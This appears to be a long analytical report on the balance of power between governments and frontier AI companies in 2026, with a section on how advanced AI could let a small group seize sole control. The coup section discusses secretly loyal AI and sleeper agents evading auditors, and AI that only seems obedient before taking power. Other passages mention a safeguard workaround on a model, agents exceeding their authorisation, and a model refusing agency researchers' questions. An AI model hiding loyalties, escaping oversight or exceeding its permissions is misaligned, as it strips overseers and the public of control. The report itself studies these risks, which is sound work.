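| US executive | Export restrictions, removal from federal contracts, investigations | Foreign access to models and chips; most new federal laws, by veto |
| Congress | Obedience to statutes and subpoenas | Federal spending and appointments |
| US courts | Obedience to injunctions | Unlawful acts by companies or officials, once someone sues |
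| US states | Safety disclosures, answers to subpoenas | Some changes to companies that charities own |
| European Union | Documentation, safety measures, fines | Sales in its market |
| Chinese state | Nearly anything from a company based in China | Foreign models in China; exports of some critical minerals |

Many of these bodies depend on one another. In February Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), so two of OpenAI's suppliers are also among its largest investors. Investors have some power of their own. OpenAI sought this autumn to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $15–20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The Japanese group SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion and owns about 13% of OpenAI, according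 to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس"* (2026) ("With SoftBank and MGX taking part"). A stake of that size gives SoftBank some influence over the company but not control of it.

The power of boards varies by company. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold most of the votes at its parent, Alphabet, so neither board could resist them for long.

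The EU has no frontier AI developer, but its AI Act applies to anyone who sells there. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and to order a model off the market. The Netherlands also has power over the industry because it controls export licences for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

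Chinese companies have much less protection against their government. In November 2020 regulators stopped the roughly $35 billion share listing of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech the month before. Ma also founded Alibaba, now one of China's main AI developers. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and no independent court could uphold a refusal. Beijing's main weakness is its supply of advanced chips, which American and Dutch export controls restrict.

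### Anthropic and the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. The two then failed to agree on how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's terms would have given a supplier a say in limits that the department wanted to leave to the law and officials' interpretation of it.

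In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the restrictions. On 3 March he designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He issued two orders under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin struck down the order that relied on Title 10 of the US Code on 27 August. Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she also found the department had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Her injunction against the order is permanent.

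On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other order against Anthropic by two votes to one. It relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. The majority held that the supplier need not intend any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that the judges found sufficient: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The department feared that a refusal during a live operation could cost lives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the act as requiring malice.

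The department had skipped steps that FASCSA requires before an exclusion, but the majority called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also saw no link between the order and Anthropic's public statements. The two courts therefore drew different conclusions about the government's motives from largely the same events. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use the act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

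Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence, since full appeals courts refuse nearly all such requests.

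In late November, both rulings stood. The Pentagon could give contractors written orders to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, but it could not enforce the broader Title 10 order.

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has given in. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on a partisan site, quotes the interview. Anthropic has kept its terms, though it estimates the cost at billions of dollars in lost business. It raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on the Nasdaq the day before Michael spoke, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude").

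### The June export order

In June the government used export law to get its way with Anthropic much faster. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all use of its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for its customers. The government acted after a "trusted partner" found a way round Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main investors and cloud suppliers. Anthropic called the workaround simple and said that similar ones worked on other companies' public models.

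Two weeks later the department let some approved American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, ending the order after eighteen days. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation took more than five months to reach a final ruling, so a court victory over an order like this one would probably have come too late to matter.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI was not legally required to comply, but it had just seen the government act against a competitor, and it delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

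### OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The directors owed their duty to the charity's mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. The board had the right to do this, and no shareholder could vote it out.

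Over the next three days almost everyone the board depended on took Altman's side. Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. The directors could have kept their seats, but the company would have had hardly any staff. Late on 21 November they agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

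OpenAI's staff faced the kind of coordination problem that Singh describes among soldiers in a coup. An engineer who resigned alone would have lost a job and changed nothing. The letter let employees see how many others would leave, and Microsoft's offer made leaving safe. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so their signatures can't be read as loyalty to Altman alone.

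A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and dismiss its directors. Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, could have contested the change but let it proceed on conditions, including that a safety committee of the Foundation could halt the release of a model.

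A board could therefore still dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. The directors who did so in 2023 were defeated because the staff could leave together and a richer company would hire them. The new structure does little to change that.

### Nvidia's chief executive leaves and returns

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so who runs it matters to nearly every developer. Jensen Huang has led the company for more than three decades.

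An open letter calling for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive drew more than 200,000 signatures. Its organisers identified about 10,000 signatories as Nvidia employees, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). The interim chief executive nonetheless announced on 17 November that the board would not reinstate Huang.

Five days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. President Trump had called for his return, and Vice President JD Vance had been making the case to directors, according to an unnamed source in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said. But Nvidia's statement emphasized that Huang had satisfied the directors of his candour, and that input from senior levels of government had persuaded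 them that his return posed no security risk.

No law lets a president choose Nvidia's chief executive, but the government decides which chips Nvidia may export and was best placed to tell the directors about the suspected spying. It is hard to say how much the White House mattered, because the share price fell and the letter gained signatures over the same days.

Other officials kept investigating. On 19 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served Nvidia with a subpoena about whether its chips or confidential information had reached China. After Huang's return, Bonta's office said those questions remained open. Three committees of the House of Representatives also planned to interview Huang.

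### The equity proposal, the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. Altman suggested a public fund that would hold 5% of each of the big American AI companies, modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1% to 5% and describes the shares as a donation. A 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation and would be worth about $62.5 billion at November's.

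The talks were at an early stage, and the plan would probably need approval from Congress. A 5% stake would give the government less voting power than SoftBank may have, and far less power than it already has through export law. But the stake could change the government's incentives, because officials who restricted an OpenAI model would lower the value of a public asset.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

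Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Its members include Michael, the Pentagon official in the Anthropic dispute, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. By 16 October it had begun working to a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

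The Justice Department has set up a matching task force. Its founding memorandum directs federal prosecutors to notify the task force, when it asks, after they open AI investigations and before they seek charges. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force is also the department's main point of contact with the Force.

Officials who used to deal with AI companies separately now have a common channel close to the president. The Force has no statute of its own, so a later president could abolish it in a day.

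### What the new Congress could do

According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new members take office in January 2027. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, since several Republican senators also want rules for AI.

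If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, which is eleven senators and up to forty representatives more than the Democrats have. Wiblin doubts that strict rules could get that much support at today's level of concern. He is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as protecting model weights better against theft, and about adding AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass.

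### Rival authorities or firms under a state

Some scholars think that large technology companies have become authorities in their own right. Bremmer argued in 2021 that they set the rules of digital space much as governments do on land. In 2017 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale described Amazon as having functional sovereignty, because it sets the terms on which other businesses trade and settles their disputes. Frontier developers seem to fit the description. They decide who may use their models and for what, and Anthropic's rules covered military use of its software. Officials also struggled to do without that software. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

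In the same year, Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied to Bremmer that states still had far more power than technology companies. The events of 2026 mostly support him. Anthropic shut down its best products when the Commerce Department ordered it to limit their use. It resisted the Pentagon by going to court, which meant asking one part of the state to restrain another. Developers have no police of their own, so their patents, contracts and share registers are worth something only because courts will enforce them.

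The sovereignty argument is most convincing where the state needs something that only a few companies can supply. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and survive, but it could not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's terms, partly because the Pentagon could turn to other developers. If one developer were far ahead and the army depended on its model, the army would find it much harder to refuse that developer's terms.

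### Is this dual power?

None of this year's disputes involved an exclusive claim to govern, which is Tilly's first criterion. Anthropic claimed a right to refuse certain work, as any contractor might. Altman accepted safety tests but objected to officials choosing OpenAI's customers.

The second criterion requires people to obey a rival in defiance of the government, and nothing like that happened in June. OpenAI's staff did turn against the board that lawfully governed them in 2023, but a company board is not a government, and they broke no law by threatening to resign. Those who signed the letter for Huang wanted a board to change its mind, and the president agreed with them.

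Only Tilly's third criterion, a government unable or unwilling to suppress its challengers, nearly fits. The US government showed in June that it was able to suppress them. It may sometimes be unwilling, because the economy and the armed forces rely on these companies. Trump acknowledged that the fall in share prices had "probably" affected his thinking about Huang. A government that spares a company for this reason still has the power to act against it.

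On these criteria, the United States does not have dual power over AI, and China is further from it. The American disputes are closer to Trotsky's example of the Junkers and the bourgeoisie, who fought over one state without setting up a second. The deepest splits so far have been within the government. In June, for example, the Commerce Department was approving Anthropic's models for chosen customers while the Pentagon was trying to remove the company from its supply chain.

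The answer would change if a developer, with help from its staff and cloud supplier, kept serving customers after being ordered to stop. But sole control can also begin without such defiance, as it did when Czechoslovakia's Communists took over from inside a government they shared with their rivals.

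## How could advanced AI help a small group take sole control?

The Czechoslovak Communists could not have taken over in February 1948 without police officers, armed workers and a sympathetic defence minister, any of whom could have refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that rulers have always depended on such people, but would no longer need them if AI could do their work. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power over a state, including an established democracy.

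### Rulers and the people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. They limit what a ruler can do, because some orders would lead too many of them to disobey, resign or talk to journalists. According to Davidson and colleagues, mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

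"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, considers systems much more capable than those available at the time. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion, hacking and administration, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the paper, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that December that if AI never advanced any further, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, of a kind that has happened before.

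Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers one company could run in 2030. They start from a forecast that the largest company will have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% of capacity they would together perform roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each working day and night.

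The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. The assumption of equal efficiency may also be wrong. But even the lowest figure is large. For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

### Singular loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader, regardless of the law or other officials' orders. Heads of state and senior officers are best placed to obtain such systems because they already have the authority to give orders. For example, a president who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want military AI to obey the president.

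Davidson and colleagues explain why armed forces might deploy AI systems that would obey unlawful orders. An army that fears its rivals are automating faster may cut its precautions short, particularly in wartime. Designers may also be unable to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If commanders still required AI weapons to follow instructions once they no longer needed operators, no one would be left to refuse an unlawful order.

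Civilian government could change in the same way. Many governments have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. A leader with cheap AI labour that answered only to him could watch far more people, enforce laws selectively against his opponents and take over bodies that exist to restrain him, such as electoral commissions.

Company leaders could also replace their staff with AI that obeys them. If AI systems had been doing most of the work at OpenAI in November 2023, the employees' threat to leave would have given them little leverage. The outcome of the dispute between Altman and the board would probably have depended on whose orders the systems followed.

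Because singular loyalty is visible, legislators, judges and officers can object to it before the systems are deployed. The danger is greatest where they have already lost the power to object, or where they choose not to because of an emergency.

### Secret loyalty

An AI system with a secret loyalty is covertly disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Davidson and colleagues think executives at a frontier developer are most likely to create such a system, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. The system would help them seize power only if other institutions, especially the armed forces, had adopted it without discovering whom it served.

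The main concern is a developer where AI systems do most of the research. Few people there would see how the company made its next model, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next long before an army tested the one it was buying.

Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their aims until they can act on them, so the idea of secretly loyal AI is not purely speculative. But in 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that such deception was still crude and easy to discover, and that hiding a loyalty in a well-known model would have taken so much technical work that the developer's other staff would probably have noticed. They expect detection to improve, but worry that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the developer they are checking, or will see too little of how it trained its models. Secret loyalty is therefore most dangerous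 when one developer is far ahead of the rest.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. It could arise in part because there are fewer frontier developers. The largest training runs may cost more than a billion dollars each by 2027, and an intelligence explosion could leave one developer without close rivals. A government might also merge AI projects into one for national security.

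Access to the most capable AI could also narrow within the company that develops it. Companies have good reasons to restrict access to systems that can design weapons or break into computers, even for their own employees. Davidson and colleagues expect chief executives, heads of state and military leaders to demand exemptions for themselves. Researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but they would lose that reason for access once AI did the research. Restrictions meant to keep these systems from terrorists could therefore leave a handful of people with abilities that nobody else could match or monitor.

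The limits the US government sought on Mythos and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 were a much milder case, because many people in several institutions could still use both models.

Exclusive access is useful even to a group without automated soldiers. The group could get better advice than its opponents on election campaigns, alliances and weaknesses in constitutional law, or break into systems its opponents could not defend. It could also use this access to obtain the other two kinds of loyalty. For example, a head of state could ask AI systems how to bring personally loyal AI into the army, and so avoid consulting human advisers who might warn their colleagues.

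Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They think the person most likely to try would start with more modest aims and act when an opportunity appeared. Some might act from ambition, and others from a sincere belief that a rival would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

### Power, money and public understanding

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar calls these seizures power grabs and discusses them alongside two slower dynamics: economic displacement, and damage to the public's ability to understand events and organise a response. She told 80,000 Hours in the December interview that she worries most about several of these occurring together.

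Labour gives ordinary people political influence because they can withhold it. Hadshar described labour to Qureshi as a "nonseizable, valuable good". If AI did all the valuable work, strikes would lose their force, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies without having to care whether citizens were healthy or employed. Oil-rich countries have a similar problem, which political scientists call the resource curse. Governments that do not need their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

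Wealth would also turn into power faster than it does now. A billionaire with a large project has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to take part and keep them working together. An owner of AI systems could instead pay for more computing power and run more copies of them, at least until chips ran short.

Public understanding might suffer even if nobody set out to damage it. Developers keep much of their work secret, and events may move too fast for people to follow without AI advisers. Those advisers may favour the companies that built them, by design or because nobody corrected a bias that arose in training. Powerful people could make things worse with persuasion campaigns aimed at individual legislators.

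The three dynamics can strengthen one another. A group that takes over a government or a leading company gains influence over what others learn, as well as money, which buys more political influence. People who cannot tell what is happening are less able to stop the group from gaining wealth or political power. Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, in which parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI and voters pick whoever promises the best state benefits. Meanwhile, a small group of company owners decides foreign policy and investment. Because nobody staged a coup, observers would struggle to say when democracy ended.

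Almost everyone would lose from this outcome, including most people who are powerful now, and Hadshar accepted that this is the strongest objection to her view. She replied that opponents might not notice in time, might be busy with a war or mass unemployment, or might accept a share of the new wealth. Qureshi also asked why people would believe what AI told them about its own makers. Hadshar answered that people learned to trust parts of the internet, and that journalists and judges may have to rely on AI to keep up. She conceded that if AI were obviously untrustworthy, people might stop using it and avoid some of the worst results.

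The reinforcement is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Hadshar calls the damage to understanding the least studied of the three, and she acknowledges that people may already be good at resisting persuasion. Each link could also fail. For example, if elections still worked, voters could tax AI companies heavily and distribute the proceeds widely before the companies' owners gained control of the political parties.

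### What earlier groups needed and what AI could supply

The groups that took sole power in Russia, Iran and Czechoslovakia needed armed followers, organisers, officials, some legitimacy and control of information. AI could take over much of the organising and information work first, because people already do it on computers. To replace armed followers and officials, AI would also need machines that act in the physical world and institutions that already depended on it.

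**Armed followers.** The Bolsheviks needed men to occupy key buildings and a garrison that would not defend the government. Robots and drones could occupy buildings in place of men if a small group controlled enough of them and could keep them supplied and repaired. The machines would not have to replace a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

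Davidson and colleagues describe four ways a small group could gain control of an autonomous military force. Three require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons. A leader might command these weapons openly, control them through secret loyalties built into their AI, or hack them. The fourth is a private force that AI designs and robots build. They argue that this force could grow quickly and in secret because no human workers would be involved. But factories and their electricity supply are hard to hide, so this route is more plausible if a company already has a large, legal robot industry it could convert. As long as the army still included human units, the group could not be sure, even with AI, that those units would stand aside.

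Of the people a small group would need to take control, organisers are probably the ones AI could most closely replace. The Bolsheviks organised soldiers through party cells in the barracks and later through commissars, whom the leadership also had to watch. Thousands of copies of one AI system could plan, pass on instructions and check the results, and they might never divide into factions as the party did. However, the copies would all share the same flaws. They also couldn't share the risks of the people they were trying to persuade, as the soldiers in the Bolshevik cells did. The advantage would depend on exclusive access, because opponents with equally good systems could organise just as quickly.

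If AI already ran payments, records and tax collection, a new ruler who controlled it could ignore a strike like the one civil servants held against Lenin's government. Replacing railway workers like those who stopped Kornilov's trains would also take robots or automated trains. Judges and legislators are harder to replace, since their decisions count only because the law gives particular people the authority to make them and others accept that authority. Governments would need to hand much of their work to AI before the seizure, probably for ordinary reasons such as cost. Otherwise, the group taking power would still need the existing staff.

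**Legitimacy.** The komitehs obeyed Khomeini because they believed in his authority, and the Bolsheviks acted in the name of the Soviet. AI could help a leader win an election or find a legal argument for emergency powers, but it cannot make people accept his right to rule. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a ruler with loyal AI could eventually disregard protests and strikes, and he might then no longer need that acceptance. Until then, he would need it from soldiers and officials. This favours people who already hold public office over a company's chief executive, who would have to give soldiers a reason to obey him.

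**Information.** The Bolsheviks closed hostile newspapers, and the Cheka watched for plots. AI could read and sort far more communications than any police force, and could write persuasive messages tailored to each recipient. Davidson and colleagues imagine officers who gain control of an AI adviser that most of the army uses, and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. This would exploit soldiers' tendency to join the side they expect to win. The plan depends on nearly everyone trusting one system, and people with other sources could discover the lie, as Turks did during the 2016 coup attempt.

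These requirements suggest that a head of state would have less to acquire than a company executive. A president already has an army, officials and legal authority, and would need AI mainly to replace people who might refuse orders. An executive might control the best AI but would still have to meet most of the other requirements.

### Would the AI obey?

An AI system able to seize a country for its operators might be able to seize it for itself. The operators would be like the weaker players in the coalition model, who help a partner that could expel them next. 80,000 Hours lists this fear among the reasons power might stay divided. People who doubted that AI reliably pursued its users' goals would be less willing to attempt a power grab with it.

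Davidson and colleagues think that fear of AI disobeying would deter a group from attempting a coup only if the disobedience were obvious. A group might stage a coup with AI that only seemed obedient, and succeed for a time before the AI took power from it. In that case, the AI's disobedience would not protect anyone else.

Some developers publish rules that forbid their models to help with illegitimate seizures of power, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies this even to requests from Anthropic. If models followed such rules reliably, they would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide. But no developer has yet made a model that withstands every determined attempt to get round its training, and Davidson and colleagues point out that some employees can use versions with few safeguards. The published rules may therefore do least to restrain the people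 most able to attempt a seizure.

The rules also require a model to judge what is legitimate, which can be hardest in a constitutional crisis. Suppose a president and a supreme court each declare the other's orders illegal. AI that always obeyed the president would let him remove the court. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI that always obeyed the court would be dangerous too, because the judges could then stage their own coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a court that claimed the powers of the whole government, but AI that exercised the same judgement would itself have some political power.

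In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, which suggests that a would-be ruler could not yet rely on AI to obey. This gives the public only limited reassurance, because exceeding its instructions does not make an agent more likely to refuse an unlawful order.

One reply to this objection is that a group may not need obedient AI at first. It could seize power with human helpers, as earlier groups did, and replace them once AI became reliable enough. It could also keep exclusive access to its systems and wait for them to become reliable. Research that makes AI follow its users' intentions would help a dictator as much as anyone else, unless developers also succeeded in making AI follow the law.

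Waiting is risky, however. The group would depend for longer on people who could refuse, and its rivals would have more time to notice. Its leader could not credibly promise to keep supporters whom he would soon be able to replace, so those who saw this coming would have a reason to desert him. If methods for making AI reliably obedient spread before the group acted, courts, legislatures and other companies would have obedient AI too.

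### How experts rate the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

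Participants rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks and once assuming they would add practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average probability participants gave to the catastrophic level.

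| Risk | No new measures | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Unsafe competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

For power centralisation, the 95% confidence interval around the first figure is 12.1% to 24.8%. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the participants to name the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only one risk, weapons and cyberattacks, was named more often, at 26.8%.

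The 18% figure covers any concentration of power and resources among those with access to powerful AI, including an unfair distribution of its benefits, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. Harm counted as catastrophic if it exceeded a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or if it did comparable intangible damage, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A participant who expected a few companies to enrich themselves while doing enormous harm to everyone else could have given a high figure without expecting anyone to seize a government.

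The absolute numbers may also be too high. Even with new measures, participants gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Participants also disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks such as cybercrime, which have past cases to count.

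The ranking is more informative than the percentages. Power centralisation was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% when participants assumed new measures. One participant called it perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. For nearly every risk, the panel held developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators mainly responsible for prevention. Preventing power centralisation would therefore depend on companies and governments whose leaders Davidson and colleagues consider among the most likely to try to seize power.

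## How large a lead would the group need?

A group with exclusive access to the best AI has an advantage only while everyone else's systems are much worse. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. How much power a three-month lead would give depends on how fast AI capability is growing.

### What three months is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles at a steady pace, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. With a doubling every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. With a doubling every six months, it is about 1.4 times as capable, and with a doubling every month, 8 times.

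If the growth rate rises over time, the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's widens even though the lead in months stays the same. Suppose each group's capability equals 1 divided by the number of months left before it would become infinite. If the leader has r months left, a follower who is L months behind has r + L months left, so the leader is (r + L)/r, or 1 + L/r, times as capable.

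| Months left for the leader (r) | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 to 1 | 31 to 1 | 71 to 1 |

Growth can't follow this formula to the end, because capability would become infinite. It would be limited by the maximum speed of chips and by the need to solve some research problems before starting on others. Suppose growth stops at the level that corresponds to r = 0.1. The leader stays at that level, and the follower reaches it three months later. The leader's advantage is at least 4 to 1 for about three and a half months, and at least 10 to 1 for a little over two months. A small lead is therefore very valuable for a short time when growth accelerates and then stops. The advantage could last longer if the leader uses that time to hold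 the follower back or to take something the follower can't copy.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that accelerating growth could concentrate power. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI did as much research as people, total effort would grow at close to AI's rate. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, followed by very rapid industrial growth as AI-directed robots build factories and more robots.

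Their example uses a growth curve that keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity in finite time. Two economies both follow the function e^(t²), but one started a unit of time earlier. The leading economy is about 20 times as large as the other at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. A fixed lead can therefore produce a growing gap, but the function is only illustrative, and the unit of time could be a month or a decade. A second example doesn't involve acceleration. If the US economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

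### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

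Seven weeks may understate how long a company stays ahead, because the count appears to treat each model separately even when the same company made both, as with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, released three months apart. Many of the changes were also too small to measure reliably. The best score rises by about two points in seven weeks, while Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 is 155 to 166.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and late May 2026. Epoch measured the lag for each day by taking the best open model and finding the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap has grown slightly. Epoch thinks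 the true gap may be larger, partly because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch. The gap ranged from four months to fourteen, which was how long a Chinese developer took to pass GPT-4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, which puts it about five months behind.

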